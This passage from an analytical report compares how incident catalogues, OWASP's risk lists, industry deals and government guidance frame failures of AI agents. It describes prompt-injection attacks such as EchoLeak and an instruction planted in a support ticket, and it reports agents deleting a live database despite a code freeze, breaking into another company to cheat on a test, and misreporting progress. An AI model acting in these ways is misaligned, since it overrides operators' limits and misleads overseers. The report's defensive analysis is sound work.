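The result for confirmation is a best case because the simulated user approved only actions that the task had asked for and never got tired. In Anthropic's study, most of the human testers approved a dangerous command. GPT-5.6-luna completed only 7 of 27 tasks with confirmation, compared with 18 of 27 with data tracking. The other four models completed a larger share of their tasks with confirmation than without any defence, though on different sets of incidents.

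### Missing details in the rebuilt incidents

Incident reports rarely name the model or include its standing instructions, the earlier conversation or the tool output that preceded the mistake. ROGUE-AI fills these gaps with neutral defaults, which avoids inventing pressure or hints but can remove whatever caused the original agent's mistake. Twelve incidents, including a version of the Kiro deletion at Amazon, never reproduced, but that doesn't show the reports were false.

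The details chosen when rebuilding an incident can also change its result. A different model rebuilt 11 incidents without seeing the first versions. The overall harm rates were similar, at 11 of 30 runs and 11 of 33, but the two sets agreed on whether the incident repeated in only six of the 11 cases. The overall rates are therefore more reliable than the result for any one incident.

Real products add their own instructions and safeguards, which the simple test program lacked. Wang and colleagues ran ten of the destructive incidents in two products, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, with approval prompts turned off. Each product caused harm in all three runs of one incident and in none of the 27 runs of the other nine. In the Replit test, both asked for permission because of the freeze. The same models had done about equally well in the simple program, but this check covers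 only destructive incidents.

### Unreported incidents and unknown totals

Public catalogues include only incidents that someone noticed and chose to disclose. Security researchers gain recognition for publishing a new attack, while a company has little reason to announce that its agent deleted a customer's files. In AIR's 336-record subset, 75 records originate from a single research site, Embrace The Red. Removing the ten largest sources raises the share of records with realized harm from 24% to 40%. AIR's researchers work for a company that sells agent-security products, and they acknowledge this conflict of interest.

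The bias could inflate the share of either attacks or accidents. A deleted database is hard to overlook, but a company may never notice that an agent sent a file to an attacker. Halamish and Tokarev suspect that leaked secrets and poor access controls are especially underreported. This matters for the data-governance framing because an agent that shows an employee a file they shouldn't have access to may leave no sign of failure. The ten disclosures among ROGUE-AI's 72 harmful incidents are therefore weak evidence that such leaks are rare.

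Even a complete list of incidents would not show how dangerous each kind of failure is, because nobody knows how many times agents ran or how often they encountered hostile text. Suppose they encountered a prompt injection in one run out of 10,000. Two harmful injections and 62 harmful accidents would then mean that a run with an injection was over 300 times as likely to end in reported harm as a run without an attacker, even though harmful accidents outnumbered harmful injections by 31 to one. A company whose agent reads thousands of strangers' emails a day faces a different balance of risks from one whose agent works only on internal code.

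Studies that begin with a known number of sessions avoid part of this problem. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 real sessions with coding agents and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. About 90% of these episodes made extra work for the developer or reduced their trust, but did not cause irreversible damage. The overall rate of these episodes fell over time, but a growing share involved broken rules or inaccurate progress reports.

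Those figures give context for the dramatic deletions, but they have weaknesses. The model that labelled the episodes matched experts' severity ratings in only 64% of a test sample. The logs came from developers whose sessions were public. The study could count only problems that a developer noticed and mentioned, so it would probably miss a successful data theft.

Investigators also need better evidence about each event. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that existing reporting relies mostly on public information, which omits sensitive details such as an agent's written reasoning or browser history. In August 2026, a coalition of more than 120 organisations proposed SAFE, a scheme to collect such material. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would preserve prompts, tool calls and permissions, file a confidential report within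 four business days and disclose certain near misses. The draft offers no formal legal protection to companies that report.

SAFE's reporting rules could also bias the record toward one framing. The incidents Axios lists are unauthorised access to another party's system, a breach of confidential information, and continued probing of a live target after the operator suspects it is unauthorised. An agent that deletes its own company's database does none of these things. Unless the final rules cover such losses, the new record could leave out the most common harm in ROGUE-AI's catalogue.

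## How industry risk lists rank agent risks

A company without time to study incident catalogues can start from a ranked list of risks. OWASP publishes two well-known ones, the Top 10 for Large Language Model (LLM) Applications and the Top 10 for Agentic Applications. The LLM list covers models that are components of an application, while the agentic list covers models that call tools, keep memories between sessions and act on other systems. Many agents fit both descriptions, and OWASP advises readers to use the lists together.

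### How OWASP makes the lists and who uses them

Hundreds of security practitioners contribute to each list. They chose and ranked the entries in earlier LLM lists by vote, and OWASP added incident data for the third edition of the LLM list, published in August 2026. OWASP reports that the agentic list, published in December 2025, drew thousands of comments and was reviewed by national cybersecurity agencies and experts from NIST, the Alan Turing Institute, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. OWASP's announcement of the agentic list names an example incident for six of the ten entries but doesn't describe any count of incidents behind the list.

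The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) is a guide for developers, software architects, security teams and their executives. It has no legal force, but according to Respan (2026), a company that sells AI-testing software, auditors and corporate buyers treat OWASP's documents as a baseline, and some companies link their controls, tests and security questionnaires to the entry numbers.

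Those numbers change between editions. LLM06 meant Excessive Agency in the 2025 list and means Unbounded Consumption in the 2026 list. A supplier asked in a questionnaire about "LLM06" with no year might describe its spending caps to a customer who wanted to know about permissions. On 12 August, the list's main page on OWASP's website still presented the 2025 edition as the latest, although the new one was already available elsewhere on the site, according to Eric (2026) in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, an article on the Taiwanese technology site iThome.

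### The 2026 list for LLM applications

The framings in this table are inferred from the causes and remedies that OWASP gives for each entry, and another reader could reasonably classify several entries differently.

| 2026 rank | 2025 rank | Entry | What goes wrong | Best fit | Also fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt Injection | Input changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend | Input security | None |
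| 2 | 2 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Private data reach an unauthorised channel | Data governance | Input security |
| 3 | 6 | Excessive Agency | The agent can do more than its task needs | Excessive agency | All three main framings |
| 4 | 3 | Supply Chain | A model, dataset or component from a third party is unsafe | Input security | Data governance |
| 5 | 4 | Data and Model Poisoning | Someone corrupts the data used for training or retrieval | Input security | Data governance |
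| 6 | 10 | Unbounded Consumption | Uncontrolled use runs up costs or disrupts the service | Excessive agency | Input security; model reliability |
| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | A person or program acts on a believable but wrong output | Model reliability | None |
| 8 | 7 | Hidden Context Exposure | Outsiders extract instructions or tool descriptions that users should not see | Data governance | Input security |
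| 9 | 8 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | A search by meaning returns planted text or another customer's data | Data governance | Input security |
| 10 | 5 | Improper Output Handling | Other software uses the model's output without checking it | Input security | Model reliability |

Supply Chain fits input security only loosely, because a compromised model or adapter can do harm without any hostile text reaching the agent. Unbounded Consumption could come from an attacker or from an agent stuck in a loop. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that one request can turn into hundreds of operations, and recommended limits on steps, tool calls and spending. These limits work whatever the cause, so Unbounded Consumption fits best with excessive agency.

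Excessive Agency's three-place rise has attracted the most attention, but Unbounded Consumption rose four. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) wrongly calls Excessive Agency's rise the biggest on the list. Misinformation rose two places and Improper Output Handling fell five. The other six entries kept the same order relative to one another, so the one-place drops for Supply Chain and Data and Model Poisoning don't show that anyone now considers those risks less serious.

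The new ranks don't closely match changes in the text either. OWASP widened the scope of Improper Output Handling in the same edition that moved it to last place. *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a column by the Japanese IT company NTTデータ先端技術, says that Excessive Agency gained little new material and concludes that a danger OWASP had already described has now appeared in practice. The Prompt Injection entry gained a good deal of material about agents. In one new example, an attacker plants text in a support ticket or issue tracker, and the agent that reads it uses an employee's high-level access to copy private code. A team could just as easily file that incident under Excessive Agency.

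### The agentic list

The agentic list has a stronger emphasis on attackers. The examples in the table are OWASP's own.

| Entry | What goes wrong | Example | Best fit | Also fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Hidden instructions redirect the agent | EchoLeak | Input security | Data governance |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool destructively | Amazon Q, a coding assistant | Excessive agency | Input security; model reliability |
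| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | Leaked credentials let the agent act beyond its intended scope | None named | Excessive agency | Data governance |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Someone poisons a component that the agent loads while running | An exploit of GitHub's tool connector | Input security | Excessive agency |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | Ordinary language leads the agent to run harmful code | AutoGPT, an early open-source agent | Input security | Model reliability; excessive agency |
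| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | Planted memories change later behaviour | An attack on Gemini's memory | Input security | Data governance |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Forged messages misdirect a group of agents | None named | Input security | None |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | A false signal spreads through automated systems | None named | Model reliability | Input security |
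| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A confident explanation persuades a person to approve a harmful action | None named | Model reliability | Input security |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | The agent conceals its actions or pursues its own aims | The Replit deletion | Outside the three main framings | Model reliability |

Half of the entries in OWASP's agentic list fit input security best, and none fits data governance best. OWASP covers data governance in a separate guide to data security, so a company that used only the agentic list would find little reason there to check the over-shared folder in the hypothetical leak.

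The Replit example shows how a heading can affect what a reader looks for. OWASP connects rogue agents with misalignment, concealment and self-directed action, so someone who reads about the case under that heading might ask what the agent was trying to hide before asking why it could reach live records. The heading suits the Hugging Face break-in much better, but that happened seven months after OWASP published the list.

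Neither list has an entry for an agent that takes the right action on the wrong person, file or account. A team could put the mistaken choice of Dana Marsh under Misinformation, Excessive Agency or Tool Misuse. Such mistakes were the most common cause of realized harm in ROGUE-AI's catalogue, so the omission matters for a company that builds its tests from the headings.

### Votes and incidents in the 2026 ranking

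For the 2026 LLM list, OWASP collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. OWASP's Steve Wilson told ReversingLabs that the project built classifiers to sort the records, and that 6,639 (86%) had enough detail to be sorted. Constantin (2026) reported in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is* that these incidents count for a quarter of the ranking and the practitioners' vote for three quarters. The project leaders kept most of the weight on the vote so that one unusual year of data could not overturn the judgement of hundreds of people.

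Rankings by practitioner vote and by incidents differed sharply for two risks. Practitioners voted Prompt Injection first, but it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top on incidents. Sensitive Information Disclosure ranked similarly on both measures.

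A simple weighted average of ranks can't easily produce the published order. If Prompt Injection ranked first in the vote and twelfth on incidents, its average would be 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 12 = 3.75. That would put it third, behind an entry ranked second on both measures, which would average 2, and an entry ranked third on both, which would average 3. Even if Prompt Injection ranked eleventh on incidents, just outside the top ten, it would average 3.5. An entry that came second in the vote would finish behind it only by ranking ninth or lower on incidents, which doesn't fit what OWASP reports about Sensitive Information Disclosure.

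An average of scores could produce the published order. Suppose, using invented scores, that Prompt Injection got 100 out of 100 in the vote and 5 on incidents, while another entry got 70 on both. Prompt Injection would win by 76.25 to 70, because a large lead in the vote counts for more when the calculation uses scores instead of ranks. OWASP's press release and the list's download page don't include a formula or the vote totals, and press accounts give only the weights.

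The missing formula matters because published accounts give different reasons for Prompt Injection's first place. ReversingLabs reports that the balance between vote and incidents determined every final rank, and that incident data could shift an entry "by a tier" where the two measures were far apart. Invicti instead says Prompt Injection stayed first mainly because of OWASP's explanation for its low incident count. The ranking depends on whether that explanation is right only if project leaders used their discretion rather than relying on the formula alone.

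### What the incident count measures

Vulnerability databases record flaws whether or not anyone has exploited them. EchoLeak, for example, has an entry but no known victims. OWASP's 6,639 incidents therefore probably include many flaws that harmed nobody, so the count does not measure actual harm. The count also covers all kinds of LLM applications, and some of the records may involve chatbots that gave people wrong answers. This makes misinformation's high rank by incident count weaker evidence about agents.

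Still, a wrong answer can do more damage when software acts on it. Invicti describes a hypothetical coding assistant that invents a security flaw and files an urgent report, which takes up three hours of an engineer's time. If another agent had permission to fix the supposed flaw in a live system, it could cause an outage without any attacker.

The ten entries also overlap, which makes counting difficult. Eric describes a diagram in the 2026 document that arranges them in three rings. The outer ring contains ways into a system. The middle ring contains weaknesses that make an attack worse, namely Excessive Agency, Hidden Context Exposure, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, and Improper Output Handling. The centre contains the resulting harms. One incident can easily involve an entry from each ring. In EchoLeak, a prompt injection led to the disclosure of private information. If OWASP's classifiers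 gave each record a single label, they could have counted many injections under the entries for their consequences.

Wang and colleagues' catalogue suggests that how incidents are labelled affects which risks rank highest. They labelled incidents by cause rather than consequence, and untrusted instructions formed the largest group. They also collected different events from a narrower field, so labelling may explain only part of the difference from OWASP's result.

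### The defence-effect argument

OWASP explains the low count of prompt injections by what it calls a defence effect. In the document's words, quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". Written out in full, the argument needs five premises:

1. Security teams put more effort into stopping prompt injection than into most other risks.
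2. Their defences stop many attacks that would otherwise succeed.
3. Attacks that fail rarely enter public databases.
4. The public count is therefore much lower than it would be without the defences.
5. A ranking of risks should reflect the danger that the defences are holding back.

The premise about effort is plausible because many products and papers address prompt injection. The premise about failed attacks is also plausible, because a company has little reason to publish an attack that did nothing.

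The claim that the defences work is harder to accept. Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences, and attackers who adapted to them defeated most of them. Ariel Fogel, one of OWASP's own researchers, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" at a conference in June 2026 (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them.

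OWASP could answer that real attackers are usually less persistent than those in Nasr and colleagues' study, or that the useful defences are those around the model. If an agent obeys a planted instruction but has no tool that could carry it out, the injection succeeds without causing a loss worth reporting. That would support the argument, but most of the credit would go to limits on the agent's permissions rather than to input filters. For Prompt Injection, its top-ranked entry, OWASP likewise recommends assuming that an attacker will eventually get past the model's defences, and limiting what the model can do and where its output can go. A security lead who cited the top ranking to justify buying another filter would be ignoring that advice.

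Those limits don't work for every entry. Eric predicted that least privilege, access checks and output validation would be the main defences for about seven of the ten. After reading OWASP's recommendations, he counted six, plus Data and Model Poisoning as a partial case. Supply Chain, Unbounded Consumption and Misinformation needed other measures. For example, a summariser with no permissions or tools can still make up a passage, which does harm if somebody believes it.

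What a ranking should reflect is more a choice than a fact. A company can use a ranking of how dangerous each risk would be without defences to see which protections it must not remove. To decide what to buy next, it needs to know how much harm another control would prevent on top of those it already has. Prompt injection could rank first by one standard and much lower by the other.

The argument could also make it impossible to justify a lower rank for Prompt Injection using incident counts, because a high count would show that the risk is serious and a low count would show that teams are fighting it well. The argument therefore needs support from something other than the public count.

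### Other explanations for the low count

Successful attacks might be uncommon because few people try them. A criminal who can steal a password or send a fraudulent invoice may not need to study a company's agent. Few of ROGUE-AI's incidents with realized harm involve prompt injection, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

The records might also be incomplete, since data theft can go unnoticed and a supplier can quietly fix a flaw in a product that runs on its own servers. The labelling problem would lower the count further.

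The three explanations predict different results in data that companies could collect:

| Explanation | Attempts in agents' logs | Decoy agents with weak defences | Detailed audit of past sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defences work | Many, nearly all stopped | Attackers often succeed | Few unreported successes |
| Attacks are rare | Few | Attackers seldom try | Few unreported successes |
| Records are poor | Many, some successful | Attackers often succeed | Many unreported successes |

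The decoy agents would have to read ordinary web pages and incoming mail, because an attack staged by the researchers would show only that the agent is vulnerable. The logs would need to separate injections that the model ignored from those it followed but could not complete, to show whether the model or the limits around it stopped the attack. OWASP could test the labelling problem by giving each of its existing records separate labels for the entry point, the weakness and the harm, and recounting.

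More than one explanation may be true, since large companies with mature security teams might be stopping many attacks while small companies fail to detect the attacks that succeed. Comparing incident rates between well-defended and poorly defended companies would then be more informative than a single total.

OWASP takes the low count for Prompt Injection as a sign that the record understates the risk, but the high count for Misinformation as a sign that voters underestimate it. Both interpretations could be right. But AI-harm databases draw partly on news stories, and a chatbot's embarrassing answer is easy to report, so Misinformation may be overcounted. A fair test would check for both overcounting and undercounting.

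Excessive Agency's ranking depends less on this dispute, because it placed high in both the vote and the incident record. Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity sponsors the project, said in OWASP's press release that it is where "expert judgment and the record agree most clearly". According to other accounts, they agree most clearly on Sensitive Information Disclosure. The two measures aren't fully independent, however, because practitioners who vote have usually read about the same incidents.

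### MITRE ATLAS, NIST AI 600-1 and Microsoft's taxonomy

OWASP's 2026 document maps its ten risks to nine other frameworks, SC Media reports. One is ATLAS, a catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems, maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. ATLAS suits teams planning defences against a particular kind of attack, but it has no natural place for failures that involve no attacker. It treats even hallucinations as an opportunity for attackers, who might publish malicious software under a package name that models tend to make up.

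NIST AI 600-1, a 2024 profile of the risks of generative AI, is much broader. Its twelve risks include information security, data privacy and "confabulation", NIST's term for false content that a model presents with confidence. The profile therefore covers all three main framings, as well as failures without an attacker. NIST lists the risks alphabetically, so the order doesn't suggest priority and companies have to decide where to start. The profile discusses confabulation mainly as a problem of people believing false answers, so it offers less help with agents that act on their own errors.

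Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own products to find weaknesses, published a taxonomy of failures in agentic systems in April 2025. It separates security failures from safety failures. The safety failures include hallucinations and misinterpreted instructions, which can happen without an attacker. Of these frameworks, it most clearly covers errors like that of the agent that chose the wrong Dana Marsh.

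The taxonomies influence one another, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. OWASP notes that Microsoft's taxonomy refers to OWASP's earlier work on agent threats, and two leaders of Microsoft's red team later reviewed OWASP's agentic list.

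## Where money, research and standards have gone

Risk lists record what practitioners worry about. Companies and governments can also favour one framing over another through what they buy, study and recommend.

### Acquisitions and funding rounds

In 2025 and early 2026, large software companies bought many of the start-ups that sell safeguards for AI. The table sorts eleven well-known deals by the framing that best fits what each product does.

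| Best fit | Company | Main product | Buyer or deal | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input security | Protect AI | Scanning of models and monitoring of AI applications | Palo Alto Networks | April 2025 |
| | Prompt Security | Monitoring of prompts and of employees' use of AI tools | SentinelOne | August 2025 |
| | CalypsoAI | Filtering and attack testing for AI applications | F5 | September 2025 |
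| | Lakera | Detection of prompt injections | Check Point | September 2025 |
| | Pangea | Filtering of prompts and responses | CrowdStrike | September 2025 |
| Data governance | Cyera | Discovery and classification of sensitive data | $540 million funding round | June 2025 |
| | Securiti | Data security and privacy compliance | Veeam | October 2025 |
| Model reliability | Langfuse | Recording and evaluation of model runs | ClickHouse | January 2026 |
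| | Promptfoo | Automated testing of AI applications | OpenAI | March 2026 |
| Excessive agency | CyberArk | Control of high-privilege accounts | Palo Alto Networks | July 2025 |
| | Veza | Mapping of who and what can reach which data | ServiceNow | December 2025 |

Input security has the most deals in this selection, which doesn't cover the whole market. Some products fit more than one row. Prompt Security can catch employees who paste company data into chatbots, which is a data-governance problem, and Promptfoo's tests include simulated prompt injections. Reclassifying those two would leave five deals under input security, three under data governance and one under model reliability.

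Acquisition prices are a poor measure of concern about permissions relative to filtering, because they also cover business unrelated to agents. Palo Alto Networks agreed to pay about $25 billion for CyberArk, which manages permissions. That is almost 140 times the $180 million F5 agreed to pay for CalypsoAI, a filtering company. But CyberArk was protecting administrators' accounts long before language models could call tools. Veeam agreed to pay $1.725 billion for Securiti, which also sells privacy-compliance software to companies that may have no agents at all.

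Acquisition prices and funding rounds don't measure what organisations spend on controlling their agents. An acquisition price also reflects the staff, customers and future profits the buyer hopes to gain, and investors in a funding round buy only a share of a company.

A list of deals also leaves out the controls that companies build for themselves. For example, Replit's engineers separated its customers' test and live databases, and an administrator may need only an afternoon to narrow the permissions on a shared folder. But companies are more likely to buy a filter than to build one, so the list probably understates the work done to prevent accidents and over-sharing.

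### Surveys of controls in place

Surveys could show more directly which controls organisations use, but the available figures mostly cover AI in general rather than agents. In IBM's 2026 study, 40% of breached organisations used access controls on AI models and data. Markovic cites a European survey by the research firm Strand Partners in which more than half of the small, medium and large businesses used AI, but only 24% had a documented approach to using it responsibly.

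IBM and Amazon Web Services (AWS) sponsored these studies. A documented approach also doesn't show that a company has a control in place, since the company could have a careful written policy and still let all its agents share one administrator's login.

Lee and colleagues' interviews with 35 IBM developers provide something closer to a count of particular controls. The developers mentioned checks on the agent's actions more often than filtering, though the list of deals might suggest the opposite. However, the sample is small and comes from one company, and the developers were describing what they built, whereas the deals concern products for sale.

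AWS interviewed executives at 128 organisations in 23 industries. Its report combines two of the framings in its advice, though it doesn't count controls. According to Markovic, AWS recommends that a company start with human approval and give an agent more autonomy only after it has proved reliable: "Treat it like probation for a new hire." AWS also recommends setting security limits outside the agent, because agents "can misinterpret or work around embedded rules".

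The comparison with a new hire has a weakness. An agent that completes 300 independent tasks without a serious error could still have a serious error rate of almost 1%, or nearly ten errors a day at 1,000 tasks a day. A change of model or tools could also make the earlier record irrelevant. The advice to keep limits outside the agent is sounder because those limits still apply if the record is misleading.

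A more useful survey would ask the same organisations about each control separately: filters on outside content, approval before irreversible actions, a separate identity for each agent, data labels, and backups that somebody has tried to restore. It would also ask how many of their agents each control covers. Otherwise, an organisation with approval prompts on one agent out of fifty could answer "yes" and look as well protected as one that uses them on every agent.

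### What developers disclose

Buyers also depend on what agent suppliers tell them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which academic researchers published in February 2026, documents 30 prominent agents. The developers of 25 had disclosed no results from internal safety testing, and the researchers found no information about third-party testing for 23. Only four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself.

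The last figure matters because many developers publish evaluations of the underlying model. These evaluations can measure how often a model follows a planted instruction in a test, but not what a particular product's tools and permissions would let the model do next. In the invented leak, a buyer would need to know whether the mail tool could send any file to any address.

A developer may have tested its agent without disclosing it. The index also describes products as of about the end of 2025, and developers have since released many new ones. Its figures are better evidence of what buyers could check at that time than of how safe the agents were.

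### Research on prompt injection

Prompt injection has become a large enough research field to have its own literature reviews. For *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues searched Google Scholar and selected 78 papers up to 20 October 2025, 37 on attacks and 41 on defences. The defences divide as follows:

| Where the defence works | Papers | Papers that also protect confidentiality |
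|---|---|---|
| The text that the model reads or writes | 18 | 2 |
| The model's training or internal activity | 7 | 0 |
| The agent's plan, tool calls or environment | 16 | 15 |

All 41 defences are meant to protect integrity, which here means that the agent does what its user intended. The last column shows that nearly all the defences that follow the agent's actions also include measures to keep data from leaving, while most of those that work on text do not.

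None of the 41 protects availability. Wang, Li and colleagues are thinking mainly of attacks that trap an agent in an endless loop or make it waste computing power, which only two of the 37 attack papers study, so the gap is narrower than it sounds. A defence that stops a planted instruction from deleting a database would count under integrity, even though the deletion would also make the data unavailable. But none of the 41 covers runaway costs, the risk that OWASP calls Unbounded Consumption.

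In 14 of the 37 attack papers, researchers used an algorithm to search for effective wording, but researchers who propose defences still test them mainly against attacks written by hand. This mismatch helps explain why so many of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested failed against attackers who adapted.

Wang, Li and colleagues searched for work on prompt injection and excluded papers on agent safety in general, so their review has no corresponding number for failures without an attacker. The figure of 41 therefore does not show that researchers neglect accidents. A fair comparison would need a second search with the same cut-off date and equally clear inclusion rules.

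That second search would be harder to design. Researchers who study prompt injection nearly all use the term, so searching for it finds most of their work. Relevant work on accidents is spread across many terms, including reliability, long-horizon tasks, rollback, human oversight and approval fatigue. A narrow search would miss much of it, while a search for "agent reliability" and all related terms could include almost any paper that improves an agent's success rate. Two reasonable researchers could easily get totals that differ by a factor of several.

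### NIST's work on identity and attacks

The framing of the problem is more explicit in official documents than in deals or paper counts, and NIST has published several documents on agents. NIST announced its AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry standards and protocols that "build public trust in AI agents". Two of the initiative's three pillars cover the development of standards through industry bodies and open-source projects, and the third is research on agent security and identity. No pillar mentions reliability or data governance, although standards bodies could take up either.

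NIST staff have since developed the identity theme in a series of blog posts. *Back to the Future: Why Agentic AI Needs a Strong Identity Foundation* (Fisher, 2026) was followed two months later by *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). The series also covers authentication (confirming which agent is making a request) and authorisation (deciding what that agent may do).

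This approach fits the excessive-agency argument best, because a company can't limit an agent's permissions separately from its user's if the agent logs in as that user. But an agent with a unique, verified identity could still send the customer list to the wrong Dana Marsh if its role allowed it to write to outside addresses.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), another NIST document and a draft from November, classifies attacks on AI systems by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge and by the stage at which the attack occurs. Its stated purpose is to establish "a common language" for this rapidly developing field, which would help security teams compare defences. But the scheme, like MITRE's ATLAS, is of little use for failures with no attacker. NIST's 2024 profile of generative AI risks does include model errors, so the agency hasn't settled on one framing.

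### Joint guidance from six cyber agencies

Six cyber security agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published the broadest official guidance on agents in May 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) puts permissions first: "Privileges assigned to agents directly determine the level of risk they can introduce." It then describes five classes of risk: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure (how agents and tools connect) and accountability.

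The classes cover all three main framings, but the agencies often present accidents and data problems in security terms. They discuss sensitive data as a structural risk, because a system that collects so much of it is an attractive target. They place model errors under accountability. Each class comes with an invented scenario, and the first three centre on a malicious person. Even the behaviour scenario involves an insider, who asks a software-update agent to "clean up the firewall logs" while it installs a patch. The structural scenario begins with a design flaw. Only the accountability scenario has no hostile party or tool; in it, several agents together produce a wrong payment or record.

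The text around the scenarios is more balanced. The agencies warn that an agent told to keep a system running might disable security updates to avoid restarts. They also call misreading human intent a common risk, which covers cases like an agent choosing the wrong Dana Marsh.

The agencies' recommendations draw on every framing. They include filters for prompt injection, a separate cryptographic identity for each agent, data-loss prevention adjusted to agents' behaviour, human approval and the ability to roll back. The agencies advise organisations to manage all of this within their existing cyber security frameworks. That makes the security team the obvious owner of the work, but the team may have little experience judging whether an agent handles refunds correctly.

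The agencies suggest that several agents approve actions of moderate consequence, with a human added for high-stakes actions. This recommendation looks weaker than the others because, in experiments by Srinivasan and colleagues, having agents review one another's work did not reliably make the results safer. Those agents were reviewing a shared project, not voting on single actions, so the finding may not apply, but a company should test such a scheme before relying on it.

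The agencies also say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information. Following this advice literally would have prevented all three versions of the invented leak, because the sales agent would never have had access to the customer database. It would also rule out much of what companies now want agents to do. Organisations that go beyond it will still need the rest of the guidance, but they will be applying it in situations where the agencies advise against using agents.

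### US guidance on uninstructed actions

In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. "Super intelligence" is the US administration's current name for AI. The voluntary practices address a different problem, incidents in which AI systems "do not act as intended or authorized".

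The agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor any adversary directed the agent to take it. A footnote gives prompt injection as an example of an instructed action, so the agencies don't treat it as the primary cause of a control incident.

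This definition nearly reverses the input-security framing. It would exclude EchoLeak, in which a stranger's email directed Copilot, but include the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI's agents chose to go beyond their assignment. It would probably also include the Replit deletion, since the agent broke an explicit code freeze that nobody had told it to ignore.

NIST, NSA and CISA distinguish a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target, from a control incident, in which the AI system is the source. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's servers, but a control incident might instead involve an unauthorised payment or a robot arm.

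The definition affects which controls the agencies recommend. They ask operators to assume that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", and to restrict communication between agents to intended channels. A filter for hostile text would do little to stop such agents. But the agencies also recommend least privilege and strict limits on network access, which would reduce the damage from both these agents and injections.

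Incidents can be hard to classify because investigators must first know why an agent acted. In the break-in, some agents joined after other agents gave them assignments. Those assignments came from neither the operator nor an outside attacker, so the resulting actions were probably uninstructed, but an investigator who saw only one agent's log might reasonably suspect an injection. Waiting for an answer would delay the company's response, so its first steps should be the same in both cases.

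### The White House accord

Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) made related commitments in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
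2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the other three layers.

The first layer covers cyber, biological and chemical risks, as well as models that hack or enter systems in unintended ways. Mascellino notes that this wording followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached beyond test environments.

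The accord set no dates, but in December the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. One aim of the controls is "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

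The accord is unusually clear about who is responsible, which many companies leave vague, but it is weaker on enforcement. The pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Because the January standards are internal, the six companies could each set a different minimum. An auditor could then confirm that each company meets its own standard but be unable to compare the companies.

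### Which failures the documents cover

The next table applies four of these documents to the three versions of the invented leak and to the Hugging Face break-in. The answers are inferred from each document's definitions and stated aims.

| Failure | Hamin | Australian Signals Directorate and partners | NIST, NSA and CISA | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A planted instruction redirects the customer list | Yes | Yes | No, because an adversary directed it | Possibly |
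| The agent picks the wrong Dana Marsh | No | Yes, as misread intent | Possibly, if it broke a company policy | Probably not |
| The agent attaches a list from an over-shared folder | No | Yes, as excessive access | Probably not | Probably not |
| Agents break into another company to cheat on a test | No | Yes, as misaligned goals | Yes | Yes |

Much of this pattern comes from the documents' audiences. The October practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, and the accord binds only frontier companies. The joint guidance is more useful to a business that rents an agent to answer email, and is the only one of the four documents that clearly covers the second and third failures. But the agencies devote just one sentence to misread intent, compared with a whole subsection on stolen or misused identities.

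## Whether the framing causes the choice of controls

The joint guidance on agents, written by cyber security agencies, often describes accidents in security terms. This framing may have influenced the controls the agencies recommended, or their profession may have determined both the framing and the controls. The same doubt applies to companies, because when a framing and a set of controls appear together, something else may have caused both, or the controls may have come first.

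### The causal claim and the evidence for each step

The claim that framings determine controls has four steps:

1. Describing a problem in a certain way assigns it to a particular team.
2. That team reaches for the tools it already knows.
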